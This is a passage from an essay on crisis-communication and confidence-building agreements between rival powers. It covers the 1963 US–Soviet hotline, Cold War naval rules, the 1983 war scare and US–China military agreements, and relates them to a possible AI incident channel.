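A serious accident might change this, but not necessarily. In October 1962 both leaders were caught in the same confrontation. But an AI failure could happen inside one country, perhaps inside one company, and the other government might see it as a rival's embarrassment or even mistake it for an attack. Either reaction could leave the two governments further apart.

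The alternative is persuasion, which in practice would mean regular meetings between American and Chinese scientists, of the kind that Pugwash provided, and some way for what they learn to reach officials. Adler's starting point applies quite well here, since leaders who have never experienced an AI catastrophe also depend on experts to tell them what one might be like. In the comments on an Effective Altruism Forum linkpost to his article, *The emergence of cooperation*, one reader reports having used the article to derive lessons for governing military AI.

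A shared fear could take a long time to form. Nye (2011) observed in *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security* that governments learn slowly, and the hotline came 18 years after Hiroshima. In *Normative Restraints on Cyber Conflict*, Nye (2017) thought the way states learn to cope with a disruptive technology was similar enough to compare, even though cyber and nuclear technologies are vastly different. AI differs from both, and it changes quickly enough that experts might agree about one generation of systems only after companies had replaced it.

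The two governments agreed to the 2026 incident channel without a shared scare, which is a problem for this view. Defenders of the view could reply that the channel requires too little of either side to be a counterexample. They may be right, but they should say in advance what would be one. They could reasonably predict that neither government will use the channel to report an embarrassing failure until a single event has frightened both.

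Even if that prediction is correct, it would be a poor reason to wait for a scare. Kennedy thought the one that preceded the hotline, the Cuban Missile Crisis, had at least a one in three chance of ending in nuclear war.

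## The case that such agreements do little or invite risk-taking

Sceptics doubt that confidence-building measures are worth having, even when two governments can agree on them. People who think rivals need to agree only on procedure, and people who think a shared fear must come first, both assume that they are. Some sceptics think such measures are a by-product of better relations and achieve little themselves. Others think an enemy can exploit them, or that signing one rewards an enemy who has done nothing to deserve it. Chinese officials and scholars complain more specifically that rules for safe military encounters make it easier for American forces to keep patrolling close to China.

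An agreement that has no effect cannot also encourage risk-taking, so a sceptic who makes both objections has to make them about different agreements.

### Do the measures only follow good relations?

Confidence-building became fashionable after the Cold War, when diplomats hoped to repeat in other regions what they thought had worked in Europe. In *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures*, first published in 1996, Desjardins (2004) argued that enthusiasts had oversold the idea, underestimated the obstacles to any meaningful agreement, and mostly ignored the political and military consequences. She concluded that these measures take as much painstaking negotiation as other ways of managing relations between states and can fail just as easily, but achieve much less.

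If she is right, rivals should not treat confidence-building as an easy first step. A sceptic can go further than Desjardins and argue that good relations produce the measures, which then get credit for the good relations. The dates give this some support. The naval agreement and the Helsinki Final Act date from détente, and the risk-reduction centres from the Gorbachev years. Even the hotline dates from the brief thaw of 1963, when Washington and Moscow also agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground.

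Others give the measures more credit. Krepon (1998), in *Conflict Avoidance, Confidence-Building, and Peacemaking*, wrote that they played an essential role in improving East–West relations, although they were secondary to negotiations on limiting weapons. *Confidence- and Security-building Measures in the New Europe* (2004), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), credits them with "a real part in easing tension". Both claims are hard to check because the measures and the better relations often arrived together, and each may have helped the other.

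*The challenges and contradictions in European confidence- and security-building* (2024) finds little indication that the European confidence-building measures led participants to believe in each other's benign intent. Military exercises remained a point of conflict between NATO and the Soviet Union, even though the measures were adopted because of concern about large exercises. The measures may still have prevented one or two misunderstandings, but that is a more modest achievement than changing what the two sides thought of each other.

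### The test of 1983

The year 1983 is a better test because relations were bad and the measures were already in place. The hotline had existed for 20 years and the naval rules for 11.

On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, a passenger jet that had strayed into Soviet airspace on its way from Alaska to Seoul. All 269 people on board died. Soviet air-defence officers seem to have mistaken it for an American reconnaissance plane, since one had been in the area that night. The Soviet government at first denied knowing what had happened to the airliner, then said it had been on a spying mission. President Reagan called the attack a massacre.

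Neither measure was much use here. The naval rules covered warships and military aircraft on or over the high seas, but this was an airliner in Soviet airspace. The hotline could have helped only if someone in Moscow had thought to ask about the plane, or someone in Washington had known it was off course. In 1985 the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union agreed to link their air-traffic controllers in the North Pacific, which might have helped if it had been in place in 1983.

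In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The Helsinki rule on giving notice of large manoeuvres did not apply, because the exercise involved staffs and messages rather than large numbers of troops. The Soviet Union reacted more strongly than in earlier years and put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert.

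Historians disagree about how frightened Moscow was. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that reviews the work of American intelligence agencies, concluded in a secret report that the United States might inadvertently have put its relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger. Nate Jones, a researcher who campaigned for the report's release, also thinks the danger was real. Vojtech Mastny and Simon Miles, who have both used records from the former Eastern bloc, doubt that Soviet leaders expected an attack. Miles makes this case in his 2020 article *The War Scare That Wasn't*.

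The evidence allows for both readings because armed forces take precautions whether or not they are afraid. Much of the case for a serious scare also comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was spying for Britain. He could report that KGB headquarters had told its officers abroad to look for signs of a nuclear attack, but that doesn't prove the political leadership thought one was coming.

Sceptics can use either account of the scare to support their case. If it was serious, the existing measures did not prevent what may have been the most dangerous misreading since 1962. If it was mild, there was little to prevent, so the measures deserve no credit for the peaceful outcome.

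But evidence from the same years weakens the idea that such measures merely follow good relations. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, American and Soviet naval delegations kept meeting every year to review the 1972 rules while all other contacts between the two militaries stopped. The one interruption it mentions was a six-month delay in 1985, after an American major was killed in East Germany. If the naval agreement had only been a by-product of détente, it should have lapsed when détente ended. Good relations seem to be a better explanation of when governments sign these agreements than of which ones last.

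### Rewarding an enemy

The hotline became an election issue the year after it opened. In its July platform, the Republican Party (1964) accused the Democratic administration of alienating allies by opening a hotline "first with a sworn enemy rather than with a proven friend". It compared the administration's general course with the one that began at Munich in 1938, when Britain and France gave in to Hitler. In the same passage, the party criticised wheat sales to communist countries, complaining in both cases that Washington had accommodated Moscow without getting anything for freedom in return.

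The platform was a campaign document, and its comparison with Munich is strained because a message link hands over no territory. It also doesn't explain how the link would make the United States weaker. Its point about allies is better, because a country that depends on American nuclear weapons for its defence has some reason to worry that Washington and Moscow might use a private line to settle its future without consulting it. However, allies can usually reach each other without special equipment, and a direct link is most valuable between governments that might otherwise destroy each other by mistake.

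Deception is a more serious worry. In the months before the Cuban missile crisis, Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet intelligence officer who carried private messages between Khrushchev and the Kennedys, passed on false assurances that the Soviet Union was sending Cuba only defensive weapons. A private channel may make a lie more convincing, because people tend to assume that others speak more frankly in private.

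This is a good reason to check messages sent through a channel, as the United States did in 1962 when it photographed the missiles from the air. It does less to justify having no channel, because a government can also lie through its ambassador. The risk is greater with notifications of military exercises, which critics of the early European measures feared could be cover for an attack.

### Seat belts for speeders

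American ships and aircraft regularly gather intelligence off the Chinese coast, much of it in China's exclusive economic zone (EEZ). A country's EEZ extends up to 200 nautical miles from its shore, and the country controls fishing, oil and other resources there. The United States holds that the law of the sea lets any country carry out military activities in an EEZ. China regards the patrols as hostile and claims a right to restrict them.

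From Beijing's point of view, an agreement on safe encounters therefore solves the wrong problem. An essay published by Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, compared a code of conduct for such encounters to "giving seat belts to speeders", since it would let the United States manage the risks of its operations and so continue them. The essay argues that because most encounters happen near China rather than the United States, Washington should accommodate Chinese concerns about sovereignty and stop blaming China for rejecting crisis mechanisms.

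*The Real Risks of Military Encounters Between China and the U.S.*, by SCSPI, a Chinese think tank that tracks American patrols, adds that rules for avoiding collisions already exist and that the general situation is less grim than the media suggest. It describes the risk as high only in certain places, such as where American forces approach the territorial waters and airspace of the Chinese mainland and Hainan island. On this view, reducing the risk depends on American forces staying further away.

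Some writers outside the Chinese government accept part of the diagnosis. UNCLOS Debate's *China and the U.S. should consider a new agreement to establish guidelines* says most of these encounters are neither unplanned nor unexpected, so rules for unplanned encounters may make them safer but will not make them friendlier or less frequent. It recommends voluntary guidelines on which military and intelligence activities are acceptable in another country's EEZ. That would mean negotiating about the patrols themselves, which Beijing wants and Washington has avoided.

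The idea of common aversion leaves out the logic of the Chinese argument. Beijing cannot stop the patrols by force without risking a war, but it may be able to discourage them by making them dangerous. The risk of a collision would then be useful to Beijing, and a code of conduct would reduce its leverage. China could therefore fear an unintended war and still refuse to make encounters safer. The emboldening effect in the earlier arithmetic works the same way.

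Admiral Samuel Paparo, who now commands American forces in the Pacific, has described Chinese behaviour in similar terms. The U.S. Naval Institute quotes him as saying that Beijing wants to create "tense, uncomfortable situations" in the hope that American and allied forces will leave.

The seat-belt comparison has two problems. The United States was flying these missions long before it had any encounter rules with China, so the rules cannot have started them, and showing that they encourage patrols would require evidence that Washington would otherwise have flown fewer. The comparison also leaves out who gets hurt. When a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided in 2001, the only person killed was the Chinese pilot.

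### What the United States and China did with their own agreements

Washington and Beijing have had such military agreements since January 1998, when their defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. American negotiators kept the phrase "incidents at sea" out of the title because it sounded too much like the Cold War. The agreement provided for yearly private consultations, as the US–Soviet agreement had, but left out the system of signals American and Soviet captains used to tell each other their intentions. When Japan considered basing its own mechanism with China on the 1998 agreement, an analyst writing for JIIA, a Japanese foreign-policy institute, questioned whether that would work, because preventing collisions requires a mechanism designed for that purpose.

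The 1998 agreement faced its first serious test on 1 April 2001, when an American EP-3 and a Chinese plane collided about 70 miles off Hainan. The EP-3 made an emergency landing on the island, where China held its crew for 11 days. American diplomats complained that for hours they could not get senior Chinese officials to take their calls. The special meeting under the agreement took place in September, more than five months after the collision.

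In 2008 the American and Chinese defence ministries agreed to set up a telephone link. A year later five Chinese vessels, two of them cargo ships, surrounded the *Impeccable*, an American surveillance ship. They tried to snag the cable it was towing, then stopped in its path. A call could not have cleared anything up, because both sides knew what was going on.

In November 2014, the United States and China agreed on rules of conduct for encounters between ships, in a memorandum that took some of its language from the 1972 agreement, including a ban on simulated attacks. They added rules for aircraft in September 2015. The Diplomat (2015) noted that the new rules, like the earlier ones, did not address the differences that cause these encounters, and that Chinese jets had again intercepted American surveillance planes that month.

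Intercepts later became more frequent. In December 2022 a Chinese fighter flew within metres of an American surveillance plane over the South China Sea. The South China Morning Post reported that the encounter led Zhou Bo, a fellow at the Tsinghua centre, to call that sea more dangerous than the Taiwan Strait. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had counted more than 180 risky intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the decade before. These are American figures, and Beijing would say that the aircraft should not have been there. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that the 2014 and 2015 rules had made Chinese pilots more careful.

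Political disputes also interrupted the talks. The South China Morning Post's *Days before American poll, China and US militaries talk crisis prevention* reports that in October 2020 a new working group agreed that the two militaries needed ways to communicate in time during a crisis. In August 2022 Beijing suspended military contacts, including the talks under the 1998 framework, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan.

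In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but Beijing declined the call. China's defence ministry said the American action had not created a proper atmosphere for dialogue. The reasoning behind the Washington–Moscow hotline was nearly the opposite, since it was meant for moments when the atmosphere was terrible. But the balloon was already down and nobody was about to start a war over it, so the refusal is weak evidence of what China would do in a graver crisis.

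Contacts resumed after the two presidents met in November 2023 and grew during 2026, when the presidents met several times. In September 2026, after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The working group met again in early November. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) reports that the American side calls the group annual, but a Chinese spokesman quoted in Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S.* (2026) counted this as only its fourth meeting.

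China seems to have been the keener side this time. Kommersant's *SCMP*, a Russian summary of reporting by the South China Morning Post, says that Beijing proposed the memorandum, and that the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about how much it should cover. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) still described progress as slow in early December. Beijing's enthusiasm may be consistent with its objection to encounter rules, since a link between defence officials could help in a crisis over Taiwan without making it safer to patrol off Hainan. According to Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to ‘avoid miscalculation’* (2026), the Chinese statement after maritime talks that May both praised communication and condemned "close-in reconnaissance".

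This record is much stronger evidence than the US–Soviet naval reviews that contact follows good relations. The U.S. Naval Institute suggests that the difference is partly due to who signed. The 1972 agreement bound the two governments, while the agreements with China are between defence ministries, and the Chinese leadership has repeatedly ordered its ministry to break off contact. An agreement at a higher level might be harder to suspend, but the leaders who would sign it are the ones who ordered the suspensions, so it may not help much if they find suspensions useful.

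### An American case against a naval agreement

Such agreements have also met opposition in the United States. In *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, Pedrozo (2012) argued that the United States should refuse to sign with China the kind of agreement it had signed with the Soviet Union. Pedrozo is a retired navy captain who taught law at the Naval War College and worked at the Pentagon while it was negotiating the 1998 agreement. He was answering several American admirals and academics who supported such an agreement. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists had also written, after the *Impeccable* incident, that an agreement to regulate military operations was long overdue.

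His most important argument is that the 1972 agreement worked because Washington and Moscow, though hostile, had similar views of the law of the sea. Both had global navies and wanted to be free to sail near other countries' coasts. China wants foreign forces out of its EEZ, so he expected it to use any negotiation to demand minimum distances, then fewer patrols, and finally none.

If Pedrozo is right, the procedural view needs correcting. Two drivers can agree on who goes first at a crossing because each accepts that the other may use the road. If one thinks the other has no right to be there, a rule about who goes first does not address the complaint. Rivals might therefore not need to agree on who the aggressor is, but might still need to agree that the activity that brings them together is legitimate, or at least that it will continue.

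Pedrozo's own evidence suggests that the two sides need not agree completely. In February 1988 two Soviet frigates deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, because Moscow held that foreign warships needed permission to pass through its territorial waters. Moscow did not accept the American view that they did not until 1989, yet the naval agreement survived the dispute. However, territorial waters are a narrow strip along the coast, whereas the US–China dispute covers the wide area where many of the two countries' encounters take place. Pedrozo also allowed that Beijing might change its mind once its navy operated far from home, as Moscow had, but Beijing's statement of May 2026 shows little sign of that.

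He also points out that most interference with American ships and aircraft between 2005 and 2009 came from Chinese civilian agencies, and that cargo ships and trawlers later took part. An agreement between navies would not have applied to them. This is a good objection to copying the 1972 text, though it has been weaker since 2018, when China put its coast guard under military command. It does not rule out a text that covers other government vessels, although fishing boats would still be difficult to cover.

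Pedrozo also worried about rewarding a rival, as the Republicans had in 1964. He thought the 1972 agreement had raised the Soviet navy's prestige, and that a similar agreement with China would suggest its navy was America's equal and help that navy win a larger share of China's defence budget. When he wrote, the United States had 11 aircraft carriers and China had none. China now has three carriers and more warships than the United States, and it built this fleet without the prestige of such an agreement.

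Finally, Pedrozo considers a new agreement unnecessary. He quotes Admiral Gary Roughead, then head of the US Navy, who was asked about an incidents-at-sea agreement and replied, "We have one. It is called the rules of the road", meaning the international regulations for preventing collisions. Yet Pedrozo also complains that China breaks those regulations and several regional agreements, and that it used the 1998 talks to object to arms sales to Taiwan. It is odd to call the existing rules sufficient if they are not working, but he answers that China would ignore another agreement too.

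The US government partly overruled him by signing the 2014 memorandum. Dangerous intercepts have since risen, which fits his prediction that China would ignore new rules. But Washington did not give up its patrols to get the memorandum, so the concessions he feared did not follow. The two militaries still review the memorandum every year, most recently in Shanghai in November 2026, as China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) reports.

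### Where the three views part

Pedrozo's account of 1972 raises the question of how much the signatories of the Cold War agreements had in common. If Washington and Moscow quietly agreed on the law, or on what counted as normal behaviour for a great power, then they needed more than the minimal shared premise, and the procedural view makes their success look easier to repeat than it is. Answering the question requires looking at what each side asked for and what it gave up, since the final text shows only what they settled on.

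They also disagree about whether conduct changed, and comparing behaviour before and after an agreement will not settle the question. Pedrozo reports that Chinese military pilots intercepted American planes more safely in the decade after the 2001 collision, when there were no bilateral rules for aircraft. By the Pentagon's count, intercepts became more dangerous several years after the two countries agreed on rules. In both periods, Chinese policy or the memory of the pilot killed in the collision probably mattered more than any agreement. Better evidence would be a case in which superiors disciplined a commander for breaking the rules, or a message changed a decision.

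The hardest cases involve a partner who rejects the purpose of the measure. A government that thinks its rival's activity is itself the danger may see a safety arrangement as permission to continue, and this could be as true of an AI incident channel as of naval patrols. The procedural view does not solve this problem unless the partner also gets something else it wants. Sceptics would expect such a partner to sign when relations are good and stop answering when they are not. If the two militaries ever sign the crisis-communication memorandum, the next US weapons sale to Taiwan will probably test this.

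## The 1963 hotline: how much agreement it needed and how it was used

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a message between Moscow and Washington could take up to 12 hours to arrive, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone* (2013). Embassies encoded the text, telegraph companies carried it, and officials at the other end decoded and translated it. Khrushchev eventually had his most urgent replies read out on Radio Moscow because that was quicker.

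Besides the delay, Kennedy and his advisers had to deal with two contradictory letters from Khrushchev at the worst point of the crisis. The first asked for a promise not to invade Cuba, and the second also asked for the removal of American missiles from Turkey. Miller recounts that Kennedy's team had to make decisions by guessing at Moscow's intentions. With a faster line, Kennedy could have asked which letter counted, but Khrushchev would still have been free to change his terms.

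### What each side proposed

On 12 December 1962 American diplomats in Geneva gave the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee a working paper on war by accident, miscalculation or failure of communication. The committee was a standing conference that had begun that year with the United States and the Soviet Union as joint chairs. The diplomats warned that one government could easily mistake the other's accident or unauthorised act for a deliberate attack, and respond too fast and too hard.

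Most of the ideas were older than the Cuban missile crisis. FAS's *Hot Line Agreements* traces them to a disarmament programme that Kennedy presented in September 1961. It included advance notice of military movements, observation posts at transport centres and air bases, and an international commission to study other ways of reducing the risk of war. In April 1962 the United States added exchanges of military missions and "rapid and reliable communications" between heads of government.

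The Soviet draft disarmament treaty of March 1962 contained nothing on accidental war or surprise attack. On 16 July, three months before the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union amended it to include notice of large military movements, exchanges of military missions and better communications between heads of government. The United States and the Soviet Union had therefore both proposed all three measures before the crisis. At that point, each had made the communications link part of a plan for general disarmament, which neither expected soon.

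| Measure | United States | Soviet Union | Agreed by June 1963? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct link between leaders | Part of a disarmament plan, April 1962; offered separately, December 1962 | Part of a disarmament plan, July 1962; accepted separately, April 1963 | Yes |
| Notice of major military movements | Part of a plan, 1961; offered separately, December 1962 | Part of a plan, July 1962 | No |
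| Exchange of military missions | Part of a plan, April 1962; offered separately, December 1962 | Part of a plan, July 1962 | No |
| Observation posts | Proposed from 1961 | Not in the July 1962 amendments | No |
| Ban on joint manoeuvres by allies | Not proposed | Part of a plan, July 1962 | No |
| No strategic nuclear weapons based abroad | Not proposed | February 1963 | No |
| Non-aggression pact between the alliances | Not proposed | February 1963 | No |

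According to the record of the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, the American delegate, Charles Stelle, said later in 1963 that the United States had concentrated on measures against unintentional war because it thought those were more likely to lead to early agreement. American diplomats had said in December that the two sides could adopt the measures together or one at a time.

Soviet diplomats answered with proposals about a different danger. The Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's *Rapport de la Conférence du Comité des dix-huit puissances sur le désarmement* (1963) lists two from February: a declaration giving up the use of foreign territory to base strategic nuclear weapons, and a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact. The declaration would have required far more of the United States, which had bases all around the Soviet Union, than of the Soviet Union, which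 had just taken its missiles out of Cuba. Moscow still treated notice of troop movements and exchanges of missions as parts of a disarmament programme and would not accept them separately.

On 5 April 1963 the Soviet Union made an exception for the link, announcing that it accepted the idea at once. In *U.S. Cool To U.K. "Hot Line" Interest* (1963), the New Zealand newspaper the *Press* reported that the Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, called it the only positive achievement of the year-old conference. The same delegates had made no progress on a test ban, general disarmament, or any of the other smaller measures.

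Moscow had already said in July that leaders needed a better way to communicate, so it is hard to argue that it had to learn this from the crisis. The crisis may have had the more limited effect of making each government willing to accept a small agreement without the large one. Washington separated the hotline from its disarmament plan in December, and Moscow did the same in April. Both had other reasons to be more flexible, but the timing makes the crisis the most likely cause.

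### What Khrushchev had said beforehand

A week after the American working paper, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy about banning nuclear tests. In the letter, which the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee reprinted, he said that a war fought with rockets would spread across the oceans within minutes and that Americans, like everyone else, would suffer enormous losses. He added that the two governments had saved humanity from an imminent danger by settling the Cuban crisis.

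Khrushchev wrote the letter before he accepted the hotline, so it is evidence of his beliefs separate from the agreement itself. It shows that he thought, or at least was willing to say, that a nuclear war would be disastrous for both sides. That is half of the minimal shared premise. The other half, that a war might start without either side intending it, is less clear in the letter, but FAS notes that the Soviet Union had expressed concern about accidental war in the 1950s.

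The letter also suggests that Moscow might have accepted inspectors if it got enough in return. Khrushchev offered to allow two or three inspections a year on Soviet territory to check whether suspicious tremors were underground tests. He wanted precautions against spying, and mentioned an American suggestion that inspectors travel without cameras, in Soviet aircraft with covered windows. Washington wanted more inspections. The test-ban treaty of August 1963 avoided the problem by leaving underground tests legal, so no inspectors went.

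Khrushchev wanted a test ban and seems to have been willing to admit a few foreigners to get one. Accepting Western observers at Soviet railway junctions would have meant giving up at least as much secrecy for little in return. The hotline was easier for him to accept because it revealed nothing about Soviet forces and applied equally to Moscow and Washington.

### The memorandum of June 1963

Stelle and Tsarapkin signed the agreement in Geneva on 20 June 1963. The main text of the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) is only a few sentences long and creates three duties. Each government must

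- look after the part of the link on its own territory;
- keep it working continuously; and
- deliver any message from the other side's head of government promptly to its own.

The third duty addressed what had gone wrong in October 1962. A fast cable would help little if a message then waited in a ministry while someone decided whether the leader should see it.

The annex is much longer and almost entirely technical. It specifies a telegraph cable between Washington and Moscow, routed through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki and open in both directions at all hours. A radio circuit through Tangier would carry messages between the operators and take over if the cable failed. Because Washington would write in English and Moscow in Russian, each side supplied the other with four sets of teleprinters and a year's spare parts.

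The two governments also had to protect the messages without exposing their own codes. The United States sold the Soviet Union encoding machines for the Moscow end. Each government prepared the key tapes for the messages it would send and gave them to the other's embassy in its own capital. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding*, the United States paid for the cable from Washington to London, the Soviet Union paid for it from Moscow to Helsinki, and they split the cost of the section between London and Helsinki.

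The agreement leaves out almost everything the two sides had been arguing about. It does not name an aggressor or a dangerous weapon, or explain how a war might start. The White House (1963) gave a reason for the hotline in its own announcement, which the Soviet Union did not have to sign. The announcement referred to the risk of war "by accident or miscalculation" and called the hotline "a limited but practical step".

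The link is "for use in time of emergency", but the text does not define an emergency either. American diplomats had intended this, and wrote in their December paper that it was neither necessary nor desirable to list in advance the situations in which leaders might use the link. They suggested generally reserving it for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for ordinary diplomacy, so that other uses would not make it less effective.

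A list of what counted as an emergency would have reopened the argument about the threat. Moscow would probably have wanted to include American bomber flights near the Soviet border, which Washington regarded as normal and necessary. Leaving "emergency" undefined allowed the two governments to finish the text in under three months after Moscow accepted the idea, but the agreement does not oblige either of them to send a message, answer one, or tell the truth in it.

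In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on measures to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war, and in 1976 they added a protocol listing six short coded messages for the hotline. The Department of Defense's *Communications Between the US and USSR in Time of Crisis* (1977) reproduces the protocol. An operator would send the word ATOM and a number. For example, 222 meant that warning systems had detected unidentified objects, 333 that something was interfering with those systems, and 444 that a missile without a nuclear warhead had gone off course. The receiving side already had the full text of each message, so the code saved transmission time.

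All six messages describe an event without assigning blame. By 1976, then, Washington and Moscow had agreed quite precisely on several ways a nuclear war might begin by mistake. This agreement is closer to a shared threat assessment than anything in the 1963 memorandum, but the two governments reached it 13 years after they set up the link.

### Why they chose text

The red telephone is a myth from films and television, and the American end of the hotline was in the Pentagon, not the White House.

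The hotline carried written messages rather than speech. According to the Arms Control Association, the two sides feared that leaders on the telephone would depend too much on rapid translation and might say something careless. A written message gave the reader time to study it and consult advisers before answering. Speech was also harder to encrypt than text. Smithsonian Magazine suggests that a telephone link was not technically possible, but this is doubtful because the section between Washington and London ran through a transatlantic telephone cable.

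The CIA's *Implications of a Direct Telephone Link* (1961) argued that a telephone link would be most clearly useful if a single missile or bomber escaped control and headed for the other country. The other side would probably believe a warning, because an attacker would be unlikely to begin with one weapon and announce it. In more ambiguous cases, a leader would be harder to believe. He might not know why his own forces were doing whatever had alarmed the other side, and could offer only general assurances.

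Text did not solve that problem, but it gave a leader a little time to find out and still allowed a fairly quick exchange. The Department of Defense estimated in 1977 that an American operator could send an urgent message of two or three sentences within five minutes of the president approving it. The duty officer first had to call the White House to confirm that the text was genuine. Translating an official Soviet message usually took about ten minutes.

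### The upgrades

By the late 1960s American and Soviet officials worried that the hotline might fail in a crisis. They discussed improvements alongside the first negotiations on limiting long-range nuclear weapons, and on 30 September 1971 they agreed to add two satellite circuits, one through the Western Intelsat system and one through the Soviet Molniya satellites. The circuits entered service more than six years later, in January 1978. The two governments then closed the radio circuit and kept the cable as a backup.

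President Reagan proposed the next improvement in May 1983. In June an American diplomat, Richard Burt, offered Moscow talks on improvements to the hotline, a separate link between the two militaries, and better data connections to the embassies. His approach apparently surprised some of Reagan's staff, and Linhard and Kraemer (1983) complained about this two days later in *CBM Discussions in Moscow*.

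Talks opened in Moscow that August. They continued even after the loss of the Korean airliner in September and after most other arms negotiations broke down. The two sides met in Washington in January 1984 and held further rounds in April and July. On 17 July they agreed to add facsimile machines, which would let leaders send maps and drawings as well as text. The agreement did not include the military link. The machines entered service in 1986.

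As in 1963, Moscow accepted an improvement in how the leaders communicated but not a measure that went further. This time relations were as bad as they had been in 20 years, which counts against the claim that such agreements only follow good relations.

None of these upgrades would probably have enabled the link to survive a nuclear war. According to Miller, a Harvard group warned in 1983 that it might not survive anything beyond the most limited nuclear exchange. Strategists in the 1960s had hoped that leaders could use such a link to stop a war as well as to prevent one.

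### June 1967

The hotline opened on 30 August 1963 with an American test message about a quick brown fox. Accounts differ on its first real use. The Arms Control Association says the United States used it when Kennedy was assassinated that November, but Smithsonian Magazine says Lyndon Johnson was the first president to use it, in 1967.

The exchanges of June 1967, during the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours, are by far the best documented. The State Department published them in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, its series of diplomatic documents. Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, backed opposite sides and exchanged 20 messages by Miller's count. Neither government had used the link in the weeks of rising tension before the war.

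Kosygin sent the first message on the morning of 5 June 1967, after the Six-Day War had begun. He said that the great powers had a duty to end the fighting, and Johnson replied that he would use his influence to help do so. An ambassador could have delivered most of what the messages contained, but each leader learned within hours that the other said he did not want to join the war.

On 8 June Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, and killed 34 of its crew. Johnson sent aircraft from a carrier to investigate. Soviet ships were watching the American fleet and might have taken the planes for the start of an American attack on Egypt. Johnson therefore told Kosygin over the hotline where the planes were going and that they were only investigating. Kosygin replied that he had passed the message on to the Egyptian president.

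This message is the best example of what the link's designers had in mind. Johnson explained a sudden military move while it was still under way, when the Soviets could see it but might misread it. The US government's history of the hotline, printed with the *Memorandum of Understanding*, cites this explanation of American fleet movements as proof of the link's worth. "Proof" may be too strong, because nobody has shown that Soviet commanders would have acted differently without the message. But Johnson gave up nothing by sending it, and it removed one possible cause of a clash.

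Two days later, on the morning of 10 June, Kosygin used the hotline to make a threat. Israeli forces were advancing into Syria, a Soviet ally, although Johnson had passed on word that they were stopping. Kosygin complained that this information was "not borne out". He warned that if Israel did not stop within hours, the Soviet Union would act, and that its actions might "bring us into a clash, which will lead to a grave catastrophe".

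The US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, later summed up the message as "if you want war, you'll get war", though Kosygin's wording was less blunt. Kosygin was using the danger of an unintended clash as leverage, assuming that Johnson feared one too. A shared belief can therefore help one side put pressure on the other.

Johnson thought he had to look firm and ordered the US Sixth Fleet to move closer to the Syrian coast. He also kept assuring Kosygin that Washington was pressing Israel to stop. The fighting ended that day, at least partly because Israel had captured the Golan Heights by then and was ready to stop anyway. Miller concludes that the hotline made the crisis worse at one critical moment.

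Kosygin's threat would have reached Washington even without the hotline. The hotline's speed may have mattered more than its existence, since Johnson's advisers had only hours to respond to a message from Kosygin personally. But it also let Johnson answer within the hour, while his ships were still moving.

Johnson's wrong information about Syria was a separate problem. Kosygin could not tell whether Johnson was lying or had believed what the Israelis told him. A direct line carries a leader's words to his rival quickly and accurately, but the leader may be repeating an ally's false account.

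### 1971, 1973 and 1979

In December 1971 India, backed by the Soviet Union, was defeating Pakistan, backed by the United States. On 12 December Nixon sent the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, a hotline message that Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, had drafted with Alexander Haig. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that they did this "to keep up the pressure". Nixon wanted Moscow to restrain India, and the message was not about an accident or misunderstanding between the two powers. Pakistan's army in the east surrendered on 16 December, and India then stopped fighting in the west. Kissinger credited American pressure with saving the rest of Pakistan, but others doubt that India had meant to go further.

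At the most dangerous moment of the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, the messages went through a channel other than the hotline. Lists of the hotline's uses always include this war, and often give the impression that the hotline helped to settle that moment.

- **23 October, by hotline.** Brezhnev accused Israel of breaking a ceasefire that Washington and Moscow had just arranged. Nixon answered over the link the same day.
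- **24 October, by ambassador.** Brezhnev proposed that the two countries send forces to enforce the ceasefire, and warned that Moscow might otherwise consider acting alone. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, read this message to Kissinger over the telephone that evening.
- **25 October, by embassy.** Nixon's advisers had raised the alert level of American forces around the world during the night. Early in the morning they sent a reply in Nixon's name to the Soviet embassy, rejecting the idea that Moscow could act alone.

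Dobrynin and Kissinger spoke often and in English, so they could pass on a message about as fast as the hotline operators could send and translate one. Sending messages through the ambassador had been too slow in October 1962, but by 1973 it worked well enough for the two governments to rely on it in their worst crisis since 1962. This suggests that a hotline matters more when a government has no trusted ambassador or other suitable person to call.

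The choice may also have been partly political. Moscow had used the more formal channel to complain about Israel and the ambassador to deliver a much graver warning, the reverse of what the memorandum's phrase about emergencies would suggest.

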